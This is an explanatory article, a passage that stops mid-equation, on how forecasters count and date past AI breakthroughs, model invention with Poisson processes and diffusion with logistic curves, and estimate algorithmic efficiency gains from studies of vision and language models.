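# How often fundamental AI breakthroughs happen, and how forecasters model invention and diffusion

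## Invention, improvement and diffusion

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) deal with two processes that run at different speeds, the invention of new methods and the adoption of existing ones. The history of the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, includes both. *Attention Is All You Need*, by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google (2017), introduced the design in June 2017. More than five years later, in November 2022, the company OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a mass-market chatbot that relies on it. By September 2026, less than four years after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026).

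In this history, "AI progress" can mean any of four quantities: the arrival of new methods, small improvements to existing methods, the growth of computation, and the number of people who use the results. Each is measured in its own unit and can change while the others stay the same.

### Neural networks, Transformers and training compute

A neural network is a program built from many simple numerical units, with adjustable weights on the connections between them. Developers train it by running examples through it while an algorithm changes the weights step by step to reduce the errors. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers, and all recent general-purpose AI systems depend on it.

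A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, using attention. For each word, it computes how much weight to give every other word, then mixes in information from those words in proportion to the weights. The leading earlier designs, recurrent networks, processed a sentence one word after another, so a computer could not do the steps for a single sentence at the same time. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence, so the number of sequential steps within a layer no longer grows with the length of the sentence.

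A large language model is a very large network, today nearly always a Transformer, that developers train on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The larger of the two main Transformers of 2017 trained on eight graphics chips for 300,000 steps of one second each, or about three and a half days. Its inventors estimated its training compute at 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, an average of nearly ten trillion operations per second for each chip.

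### Four quantities under one name

The results in the 2017 paper show the first three quantities separately. The test was translation, scored with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a machine's translation matches translations by people. On English to German, the smaller Transformer scored 27.3 after 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP of training. The best earlier system, a combination of several networks of an older type, had scored 26.36 with about 23 times as much computation, so the Transformer's higher score indicates a new method.

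The larger Transformer then reached 28.4 with seven times the computation of the smaller one. It used the same method with a bigger network and longer training, so nearly all of the extra 1.1 points came from more computation. In English-to-French translation, however, the smaller Transformer scored 38.1, behind several older systems, while the larger one beat them all with 41.8. A forecaster who had seen only the smaller model's French result would have had no reason to think that anything important had happened.

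Incremental improvements are small gains within an existing method, and the paper contains one that fits in a single formula. Attention compares a set of "queries" Q (what each word is looking for) with a set of "keys" K (what each word has to offer) and uses the match to weight the "values" V (the information to pass on):

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

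The softmax function turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one, and d<sub>k</sub> is the length of each query and key. Other researchers had already used the same formula without the square root. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that long vectors make the products so large that the softmax leaves the training algorithm almost no signal to learn from, so they divided by √d<sub>k</sub>. Much work of this kind yields no improvement. For example, the same team got nearly identical results from a fixed and a learned way of encoding each word's position.

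An invention is the first working demonstration of a new method. It counts as a breakthrough if it is large enough to change what most of the field works on or what its systems can do. According to *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers proposed attention mechanisms in 2015, and for the next two years the literature mostly modified them or applied them to further tasks. The Transformer, which came later, was the first design for its kind of task to rely on attention alone. *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) records that by 2019 it was the leading approach to many mainstream language tasks, and that researchers had begun to generate images with it. The Transformer is a breakthrough by either criterion. Whether the 2015 attention mechanism counts as a separate one depends on how large a change the definition requires, so the choice of threshold affects the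 total count.

Since then, the quantities have become harder to separate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, attributes earlier gains largely to bigger models, more data and more computation in initial training. From January 2025 onwards, according to the report, improvement came increasingly from post-training (further training after the initial phase) and from extra computation at the time of use. Post-training belongs under methods, whether as an invention or as a run of small improvements, and the extra computation belongs under computation, but a rising test score reflects both.

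Loose use of the word "breakthrough" adds to the difficulty. In the previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the chair, Yoshua Bengio, used it to describe the performance of OpenAI's model o3 on a test of abstract reasoning. He meant a jump in the score, which he linked to more computing power for each problem. Under the definition above, a breakthrough can cause such a jump, but so can spending more on an old method.

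### From a working method to widespread use

Diffusion is the spread of an existing method or product among developers, users or firms, and it starts well after the invention. Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events* lists several steps between the Transformer's invention in 2017 and ChatGPT's release in 2022. In September 2019 OpenAI published research on adjusting a language model, GPT-2, to human preferences. In January 2022 it published InstructGPT, a set of models that followed instructions better and made up fewer facts. Ten months later it released ChatGPT as a free research preview using GPT-3.5, which introduced the public to all of these advances at once.

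Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, divide the path into four stages. Developers first produce a model with some capability, then build products on it. Users then have to learn what the products are good for and change their habits. Finally, organisations change, and sometimes laws do too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the later stages are slow whatever happens in the first, and they warn against confusing diffusion with deployment, which is when a capability becomes available to users.

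OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Almost a year later, fewer than 1 percent of users used these models on any given day. Use then rose sharply with the release of GPT-5, which included a switch to choose the model automatically. The capability was already available, and much of the increase came from the product's design. Dating the arrival of thinking models by their use would therefore put it about a year too late.

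The adoption rate measures how far a technology has diffused, as the share of possible users who use it at a given date. The ceiling is the level at which adoption stops growing. Both depend on who counts as a possible user. For example, 1.2 billion weekly users are about 15 percent of a world population of roughly eight billion, but a much larger share of adults with an internet connection.

### Three shapes of growth

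Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so it has a constant doubling time. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve that starts almost exponentially and flattens towards a ceiling. In symbols, if N is the number of users, r the initial growth rate and K the ceiling, the logistic curve obeys

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

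While N is small, the bracket is close to one and growth is almost exponential. As N approaches the ceiling, K, the bracket and the growth both fall towards zero. N increases by the largest absolute amount per unit of time when it is half of K. The table compares three hypothetical products that each start with 10 million users. The first adds 10 million a year, the second doubles every year, and the third starts at the same pace as the second but has a ceiling of 1,000 million.

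| Year | Linear (millions) | Exponential (millions) | Logistic (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 39 |
| 4 | 50 | 160 | 139 |
| 6 | 70 | 640 | 393 |
| 8 | 90 | 2,560 | 721 |
| 10 | 110 | 10,240 | 912 |

At year 2 the exponential and logistic products differ by a million users, which is less than the rounding in most company announcements. By year 10 the exponential product has eleven times as many users as the logistic one, and more users than there are people on Earth. The forecast depends almost entirely on which curve a product is following, and early data cannot show which one it is.

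### Arrivals at a constant rate

Breakthroughs need a different kind of model, because they are separate events and there are few of them. The usual starting point is the Poisson process, a model in which events arrive independently at a given average rate. For breakthroughs that average is the arrival rate, the expected number per year, which mathematicians write as λ. The probability of exactly k arrivals in t years is

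$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\lambda t}(\lambda t)^k}{k!}$$

and the probability of waiting longer than t years for the next one is e<sup>−λt</sup>.

At a purely illustrative rate of 0.4 breakthroughs a year, or four per decade, the average wait between breakthroughs is two and a half years. Under the formula, individual waits vary widely. About a third last less than a year, while one in seven lasts longer than five. Some 67 percent of years contain no breakthrough, 27 percent contain one and 6 percent contain two or more. Decades vary as well, with 9 percent bringing one breakthrough or none and 11 percent bringing seven or more.

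λ is fixed at 0.4 in all of this, but people who lived through a decade with seven arrivals would probably conclude, wrongly, that the field was accelerating, or that it had stalled if the decade had only one. A cluster or a long gap can still be evidence that the rate has changed, but a forecaster first has to ask how often a constant rate would produce the same pattern.

The Poisson formula assumes that breakthroughs occur independently, which fits the Transformer poorly. The Transformer uses attention without recurrence, so it could hardly have been invented before attention. If one breakthrough makes the next more likely, breakthroughs will cluster more than the formula predicts.

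Invention and diffusion need separate models because their mechanisms differ. In the logistic equation, used for diffusion, growth depends on the current number of users, as it would if users told their friends. In the Poisson process, used for invention, the number of past breakthroughs has no effect on the next. Chance also matters far more when events are few. The typical scatter in a Poisson count is the square root of the expected number, so if four breakthroughs are expected in a decade, the scatter is two, or half the expected number. For a hundred million independent decisions to sign up, it is ten thousand, or 0.01%. Real adoption is noisier because people copy each other, but it is still smooth enough to fit with a curve.

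### The forecaster's two questions

AI forecasters therefore have to estimate both when the next method will arrive and how fast a method will spread once it exists. A curve of user numbers helps only with the second estimate.

In October 2025, Altman announced more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, up from 100 million in 2023 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). Counting from November 2023, that is three doublings in 23 months, or one every seven to eight months. A forecaster who extrapolated that pace for another year would have predicted about 2.4 billion users. The figure Altman gave a year later was half of that, so the exponential curve was a poor choice, and a logistic curve with a sensible ceiling would have come closer.

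Even a perfect fit would not have shown when new methods would arrive. OpenAI introduced its thinking models in late 2024, in the middle of those 23 months. The user numbers from before the release are equally compatible with a release that year, three years later or never. The numbers from after it are hardly more informative, because few people used the new models on a typical day.

The inference also fails in the other direction, from invention to diffusion. In the summer of 2017, readers of Vaswani and colleagues knew about a new method and its scores on translation and English parsing. They couldn't tell from those scores whether a chatbot for the general public was two years away or ten.

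## Listing and dating past AI breakthroughs

The arrival rate of breakthroughs is the number of past breakthroughs divided by the length of the period in which they are counted. Both numbers depend on a list, and the field has no authoritative one. Anyone making a list must decide which events are large enough, which year each belongs to, when the period starts, and who settles the doubtful cases. Published lists differ on all four points, and the highest rate they imply is almost two hundred times the lowest.

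### Published lists

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander listed six discoveries that led to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with at least one layer between input and output) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer and the large language model in 2017, RLHF and chatbots in 2022, and test-time reasoning in 2024. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model towards the answers that people prefer. Test-time reasoning is the method behind OpenAI's thinking models. Alexander made the list to forecast how long the next discovery of similar size would take to arrive.

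Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, count three breakthroughs in 14 years: AlexNet (the image-recognition network that opened the deep learning era in 2012), the Transformer, and large language models. Freethink's 2025 essay *There are no new ideas in AI* lists four: deep neural networks in 2012, Transformers and language models in 2017, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2022, and reasoning in 2024.

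In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge in 2016, the physicist Alex Wissner-Gross listed six widely publicised AI achievements from the previous thirty years, including the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov.

Other lists are much longer. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) covers 121 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models that starts in 1950, and Epoch AI's *Records* classes 1,128 of 3,731 models as notable. The table converts each list into a rate. When a list's window opens with an event, the last column leaves that event out, which makes a considerable difference for short lists.

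| List | Window | Events | Per decade | Per decade without the opening event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | 1950–2026 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The same list from 2010 | 2010–2026 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Lu and colleagues | 2012–2026 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Freethink | 2012–2025 | 4 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Wissner-Gross, Edge | 1986–2016 | 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* | 1952–2022 | 121 | 17 | 17 |
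| Epoch AI, notable models | 1950–2026 | 1,128 | 148 | 148 |

Alexander's list and Epoch's database cover the same 76 years, and the difference between six events and 1,128 comes from the threshold.

### What counts

According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, the best result on a recognised benchmark, over a million monthly users, a training cost of more than a million dollars, or historical significance. Epoch's staff can also add models that they judge equally important. Some of these conditions have little to do with invention, since a million monthly users is a sign of diffusion and a million-dollar training run is a sign of heavy computation. A company can therefore add to Epoch's total by repeating a known method at greater expense.

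Epoch's rules are stricter about ideas that nobody has built. Epoch includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, but excludes a historically significant theoretical work on such systems because it reports no trained model. This matches the definition of an invention as a first working demonstration.

Epoch has also changed its citation threshold. Its older *Epoch Database Guide* required 1,000 citations, and its overview of the database still gives that figure. Another older page, *Large-Scale AI Models*, put the number of notable models at over 800. The rise to 1,128 reflects new releases, old models that staff added later and the rule change, so it doesn't measure the pace of invention.

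The Median Group used a narrower criterion, building a forecasting model on a list of AI "insights". *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* defines an insight as an advance in understanding that improves capability without using more resources. This definition excludes gains from extra computation, but it sets no minimum size for an insight, so whoever compiles the list still has to choose one.

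Measurement could in principle replace some of this judgement. The research project AI Impacts looks for sudden jumps by calculating how many years of progress at the earlier pace a new result represents. It applied this test to ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs label photographs. Every team in 2010 and 2011 mislabelled at least 25 percent of the images, and in 2012 AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 percent. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this jump equalled three years of earlier progress on the raw error rate, four on its logarithm and six on its reciprocal. All three fall short of the project's ten-year threshold. However, two years of earlier results are a weak basis for estimating the earlier pace, and they cannot show which of the three scales is right.

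Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, although several other accelerating curves also fit the individual measures well. Lu and colleagues leave reasoning off their list of breakthroughs and put AlexNet first. A forecaster who relied on measured jumps might put reasoning first and leave AlexNet off.

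The remaining cases require judgment, and the people judging them are rarely independent of one another. The European Commission's *AI History Timeline* lists selected breakthroughs since 1950 and says that online sources inspired the selection. Alexander and Freethink list the same four events since 2010, and their dates differ only for deep learning, by two years. The four events may stand out on any reasonable criterion, or both lists may simply follow the standard account of AI history.

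### Which date

The possible dates for a breakthrough can be far apart, as they are for convolutional networks, the family that includes AlexNet. These networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so they can recognise a shape learned in one corner when it appears in another. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who is himself a party to disputes over credit in the field, traces their history in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013). Kunihiko Fukushima introduced the design in 1979, but he trained it with a learning rule other than backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards from a network's errors to find how each weight should change. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained such layers with backpropagation in 1989.

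Schmidhuber's longer survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), adds that the later contest winners also relied on max-pooling, which condenses the output of each layer, and on fast graphics cards. The first paper could therefore be the one from 1979 or 1989, while the result that convinced the field came in 2012.

The Transformer's first paper and first convincing result both date from 2017, but wide public use of both the Transformer and RLHF began with ChatGPT in 2022. If Alexander had dated events by wide public use, his 2017 and 2022 entries would have merged, and reasoning would have moved from 2024 to 2025. Dating events by first paper would have moved deep learning to before 2010. Either rule would have reduced his four recent events to at most three.

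Large language models are harder still to date. Lu and colleagues describe AI's breakthroughs as recent, discrete events with specific dates, and they treat language models as a third wave that began after 2022. Alexander lists them under 2017, with the Transformer. The two dates are about five years apart, and only Lu and colleagues count language models as a separate event.

Another way to date a breakthrough is to look for a change in a measured trend. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* reports that the training compute of milestone systems doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, which supports a date of 2010 to 2012 for deep learning. The same data show a separate trend of very large models starting in late 2015, which none of the short lists includes. This second trend was a change in spending on computation, and compute data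 cannot show whether a new method caused it.

The most useful date for forecasting invention is usually that of the first convincing result, because a first paper may not prove anything yet and wide use is part of diffusion. The exact day is seldom known. When Epoch knows only the year of a model, it enters 1 July. This doesn't affect a count per decade, but it would create false clusters in a study of monthly gaps.

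### From algorithm or dataset to result

In his review, Wissner-Gross examined the gap between an idea and its convincing result. For each of six advances, he identified a key algorithm and a key dataset and recorded how old both were when the advance happened.

| Year | Advance, as he describes it | Algorithm and its age in years | Dataset and its age in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | Hidden Markov model, 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts, 3 |
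| 1997 | Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov | NegaScout search, 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 |
| 2005 | Google's Arabic and Chinese translation into English | Statistical machine translation, 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens (word-sized units) of web and news text, 0 |
| 2011 | IBM Watson's victory in the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts, 20 | 8.6 million documents, including Wikipedia, 1 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet's near-human object classification | Convolutional network, 25 | ImageNet, 4 |
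| 2015 | Google DeepMind's parity with people in 29 Atari games | Q-learning, 23 | A collection of over 50 Atari games, 2 |
| | Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

When the breakthroughs happened, the algorithms were on average about 18 years old and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross inferred that data, rather than algorithms, may have been the limiting factor. On this view, the algorithms for the next breakthroughs have often already been published but go unused until a large, good dataset is available, and building datasets could make breakthroughs come ten times faster.

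If any single case is dropped, the mean age of the algorithms stays between 17 and 20 years and that of the datasets between two and just over three. The problems are in how he picked and measured the cases. He started from famous successes, so the sample contains no dataset that failed to produce a breakthrough. He also gives no ages for computer hardware, which improved enormously over the same period.

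He also dated algorithms and datasets by different rules. He counted an algorithm's age from its original proposal, even though every system but Deep Blue used a later variant. But he counted the age of Watson's documents from their latest update, and of Google's text from the year the company gathered it. Counting from Wikipedia's launch in 2001 would make Watson's dataset ten years old instead of one. ImageNet's date is ambiguous by a year. He used 2010, when the first contest was held, while AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* gives 2009 for the release of the data. Among the algorithms, counting from Fukushima's network would make GoogLeNet's 35 years old rather than 25.

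A more serious problem is that the 18-year average is a poor guide to how long an algorithm published today will take to lead to a breakthrough. Subtracting the ages from the years shows that all six algorithms date from between 1983 and 1992, while the results extend from 1994 to 2015. The ages rise from 10 years in the earliest case to 25 and 23 in the last two, mainly because the results got later while the algorithms stayed in the same decade. If the lag were a stable 18 years, the results of the mid-1990s would have used algorithms from the mid-1970s.

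The dataset dates, by contrast, get later as the breakthroughs do, running from 1991 to 2013, which gives the data hypothesis some support. But researchers also assemble data because a result already looks achievable. Google's translation text, gathered in the year of the breakthrough, could be an example.

### The lag since 2017

Freethink's essay makes the strongest case for the same hypothesis about later systems. It links each of its four breakthroughs to a new source of data: ImageNet for AlexNet, the text of the web for the Transformer, human ratings for RLHF, and "verifiers" for reasoning models. A verifier is a tool, such as a calculator or a compiler, that can check a model's answer automatically. The essay argues that the underlying mechanisms of all four existed by the 1990s. It traces both RLHF and reasoning to policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning techniques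 that it dates to 1992.

Those dates yield lags outside the range of Wissner-Gross's sample. Measured from 1992, RLHF took 30 years to produce a breakthrough and reasoning took 32, both longer than any of his six cases. ChatGPT also needed the Transformer, which was five years old in 2022, half the shortest lag in his table. The Transformer produced record translation scores in the paper that introduced it, so its own lag was zero, or two years if measured from attention in 2015. For breakthroughs since 2017, the lag can therefore range from zero to 32 years, depending on which algorithm a reader treats as key.

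The data has also become harder to date. The essay describes each milestone as the first use of its data source at scale, so by definition the data can never be older than the breakthrough. By ordinary dating, web text was not new in 2017, since Wissner-Gross's own table lists Google training on well over a trillion tokens of web and news text in 2005. Calculators and compilers are also older than policy gradients. Of the three data sources since 2017, only the human ratings fit his pattern of old algorithms and new data.

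The essay's better evidence is an experiment in which researchers spent about a year building a language model on a different design from the Transformer. It performed about as well as a Transformer trained on the same data. If that result holds generally, the Transformer was replaceable and the data mattered more. However, the alternative came after the Transformer, so the experiment does not show that the algorithms of 2016 would have been enough.

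Wissner-Gross suggested in 2016 that, with the right training data, existing algorithms and hardware might within a few years write long compositions at a human level, pass standardised exams or even pass the Turing test. The chatbots that later took on such tasks relied on a design published in 2017. No one appears to have repeated his count systematically for the years since, and his figure of 18 years is not reliable enough to use in a forecast.

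### Hindsight and rediscovered ideas

*Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, confirmed in an interview published in 2018 that many people had invented backpropagation independently before his well-known 1986 paper. He said machine learning researchers then lost interest in it because a rival method, the support vector machine, did better at recognising handwritten digits, which had been a classic success for backpropagation.

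Lists of past AI breakthroughs are subject to hindsight selection. The compiler knows which line of research succeeded and looks for the work that led to it, which leaves out work that didn't contribute. A list made when support vector machines were ahead would probably have included them and might well have left out backpropagation, whereas today the reverse is true because neural networks won.

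Alexander's list openly covers only the ancestors of the language model, and it has no entry between 1967 and 2010. Wissner-Gross, who compiled his list before language models became dominant, includes three advances from that gap. From 1986 to 2016, he lists six events and Alexander lists one. Each list suits its author's purpose, but someone forecasting AI breakthroughs in general, including ones that may lead away from language models, will get too low a rate by counting only their ancestors.

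The opposite error affects recent events, because compilers have had decades to forget the minor advances of the 1970s but only two years to reconsider those of 2024. Large databases are also skewed toward recent years. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022) uses 238 notable models from the 1950s to 2022, 80 percent of them from after 2010, and warns that the data are reliable only for the last decade. On 13 June 2026, Epoch AI's full database held 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from after it. The annual rate is more than fifty times as high in the later period, but Epoch took the earlier entries mainly from textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search, so some of the apparent acceleration comes from how it collected the data.

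Rediscovery complicates the count further. Listing every independent inventor of backpropagation would count one idea many times, but listing only the first would miss the later work that made the idea useful. A workable rule is to list each method once, dated to its first convincing result, and to record earlier versions in a note.

Records made at the time reduce the influence of hindsight. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses histories that list many discoveries rather than a few chosen landmarks. Two of them follow progress on nanoGPT, a small language model, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of images. But many entries in these histories are incremental improvements, so they measure something closer to the steady work between breakthroughs.

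### Windows that open with an event

The phrase "three breakthroughs in 14 years" contains a bias of its own, because the 14 years begin with AlexNet. Suppose that breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate λ. A window of T years that opens at an arbitrary moment will contain λT of them on average. If the compiler opens it at a breakthrough, that event is certain to be inside, and the remaining time adds another λT on average. Dividing the total by T then gives an average estimate of

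$$\frac{1+\lambda T}{T}=\lambda+\frac{1}{T}$$

The excess is 1/T. For 14 years, it is 0.7 breakthroughs per decade, a third of the rate that Lu and colleagues' count implies. Leaving out AlexNet while keeping the 14 years lowers the estimate from 2.1 to 1.4 per decade. In a five-year window, the excess would be two per decade, which could easily exceed the true rate.

Ending the window on an event as well as starting it on one inflates the rate further. Freethink lists four breakthroughs from 2012 to 2024, and the choice of dates guarantees the first and last. Counting only the two in between lowers the rate from 3.3 to 1.7 per decade.

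This correction does not remove the effect of starting the count after a long drought. Neural networks were a minority interest for decades before 2012, and a window that begins with their return leaves those years out. The publication data of Lu and colleagues cover the 36 years from 1990 to 2025. Three breakthroughs in that period is a rate of 0.8 per decade. Lu and colleagues use only AlexNet and the Transformer to divide the period into cycles, and counting just those two gives 0.6 per decade.

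### A worked list

A forecaster can state these choices before counting. For example, a count could use the usual threshold, that a breakthrough changes what most of the field works on or what its systems can do, and date each event by its first convincing result. It could cover January 1990, when a large body of publication data begins, to October 2026. The four events on which Alexander and Freethink agree would then be deep learning in 2012, the Transformer in 2017, RLHF and chatbots in 2022, and reasoning in 2024. That is four events in almost 37 years, or 1.1 per decade.

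A stricter threshold that counts only deep learning and the Transformer lowers the rate to 0.5. Keeping the original threshold but starting the window in 2012, and excluding the event that opens it, raises the rate to 2.1. Using the longer window requires assuming that the underlying rate was the same in the 1990s, when there were far fewer researchers, as in the 2020s. The shorter window doesn't require that assumption, but its estimate is based on only three events.

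The list should also include a record of rejected candidates. Someone compiling it in 2011 could have argued that speech recognition, Deep Blue, Google's translation system and Watson met the same threshold, since each appeared to change what AI systems could do. Adding those four doubles the count to eight and the rate to 2.2 per decade.

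## Measuring how much progress came from a few large inventions

A count gives every breakthrough on the list the same weight. Forecasters also need to know how much each one contributed, because that determines how far they can extrapolate past progress. The sum of many small gains is fairly predictable. If most progress came from one or two large inventions, the future rate depends on whether another of that size arrives.

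Two hypothetical fields each became 1,024 times more efficient over the past decade. In the first, researchers made 100 improvements of about 7 percent each. In the second, they made two, each by a factor of 32. If improvements of the same sizes keep arriving at the same average rates, as a Poisson process, the first field will probably see 90 to 110 more in the next decade, for a total gain of about 500-fold to 2,000-fold. The second has a 14 percent chance of no gain and a 27 percent chance of a 32-fold gain. It also has a 32 percent chance of three or more improvements, which would make it at least 32,768 times more efficient.

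### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare different kinds of inventions by how much computation each one saves. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better algorithm reduces the computation needed for the same performance. If the old algorithm needs C operations and the new one needs C/f, the gain is f. "Algorithm" here includes the network's design and the whole training recipe.

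Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained well-known image-recognition networks and recorded how much computation each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. AlexNet took 90 passes through the training images. EfficientNet, from 2019, took four, about 22 times fewer, and each pass needed half as many operations. The gain in efficiency is therefore 22 × 2, or 44. This figure depends on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet had already reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30.

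A 44-fold gain in seven years means the required computation halved every 16 months. The same data show how large each step was. Gains multiply, so the last column measures each step's share on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same.

| Most efficient network | Year | Gain over AlexNet | Gain over previous record | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 39% |
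| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 2.6 | 25% |
| ShuffleNet, version 1 | 2017 | 21 | 1.9 | 17% |
| ShuffleNet, version 2 | 2018 | 25 | 1.2 | 5% |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44 | 1.8 | 15% |

No single network accounts for most of the gain, and each combined several ideas. However, the measurement starts with AlexNet, so it omits AlexNet's own contribution. Hernandez and Brown consider this their main source of underestimation. They suggest that enlarging an earlier game-playing program until it matched AlphaGo, the system that beat leading Go professionals, could easily have taken a thousand times more computation than AlphaGo did. In contrast, starting a count of breakthroughs with a breakthrough biases the estimated rate upward.

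### Estimates from published results

Retraining old networks is expensive, so later researchers fitted statistical models to published results. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did this for ImageNet and found that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown had estimated 16 months, and Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference partly to the earlier study's target, AlexNet's accuracy, being easy to reach. In their model, the halving time is almost eight months for a network that labels 60 percent of images correctly and about three weeks for one that labels 88 percent correctly. Old designs would need far more computation to reach the harder target, if they could reach it at all.

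Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) from its number of weights, N, and the amount of training text, D:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other constants are fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues then replaced N (model size) and D (amount of training data) with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the year of publication. A model from 2020 therefore performs like a larger model from 2015 trained on more data, and the fitted growth rate measures algorithmic progress. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval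 of roughly 5 to 14 months.

Extrapolating that pace from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, the figure that later work often quotes. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and say they observed no gain even half that large in their data. They also estimated that the Transformer alone contributed a 7.2-fold gain (interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about 20 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

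These results can't rule out a history with a few large changes, even though they look like steady progress from many sources. Both statistical models assume a constant rate of improvement, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against reading their result as evidence that the pace was constant. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents α and β could change over time, and these predicted the data almost as well as their preferred model.

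### Removing components one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for total algorithmic progress by measuring the contributions of individual innovations. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a system to measure its contribution. They replaced components of a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, tiny by current standards, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss after each replacement.

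| Component | Newer version compared with older one | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network | RMSNorm before each block, instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Optimiser, which adjusts the weights | AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which marks the order of words | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function, which turns a unit's input into its output | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
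| Learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each adjustment | Differences among three common schedules | Under 1.05 |

All of these are incremental improvements, and together they help less than their separate gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with older versions of the normalisation, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. They also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017. Here the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9.

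Their explanation is that the components of a modern design suit one another, so an old component does more harm there than it did in its original design. The size of the shortfall depends on the method. When they measured the two gains from individual training runs instead of curves fitted across many runs, they got 2.7 and 5.9. Both are still well below the predictions, so a forecaster who multiplies gains from separate papers will overestimate progress.

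Some changes are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. These were factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each word), up to 3 for better training data, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplying these together and by 7.9 gives a total of about 76. The published figure of 22,000 is about 290 times larger.

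### A gain that grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gain in scale-dependent innovations, whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of computation used. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each family they found the lowest loss at every level of computation, C, and fitted a curve:

$$L-1.9=A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

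The 1.9 is the estimated error that no model can remove. The exponent α, which determines how quickly extra computation reduces the rest of the error, was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. It was 0.089 for the retro Transformer, so the improvements since 2017 hardly changed the exponent. A separate test of the optimiser also found little difference.

The gap between 0.093 and 0.067 looks small, but its effect compounds. Setting the two curves equal shows how much computation an LSTM needs to match a given Transformer:

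$$C_{\text{LSTM}}\propto C_{\text{Transformer}}^{\,0.093/0.067}\approx C_{\text{Transformer}}^{\,1.39}$$

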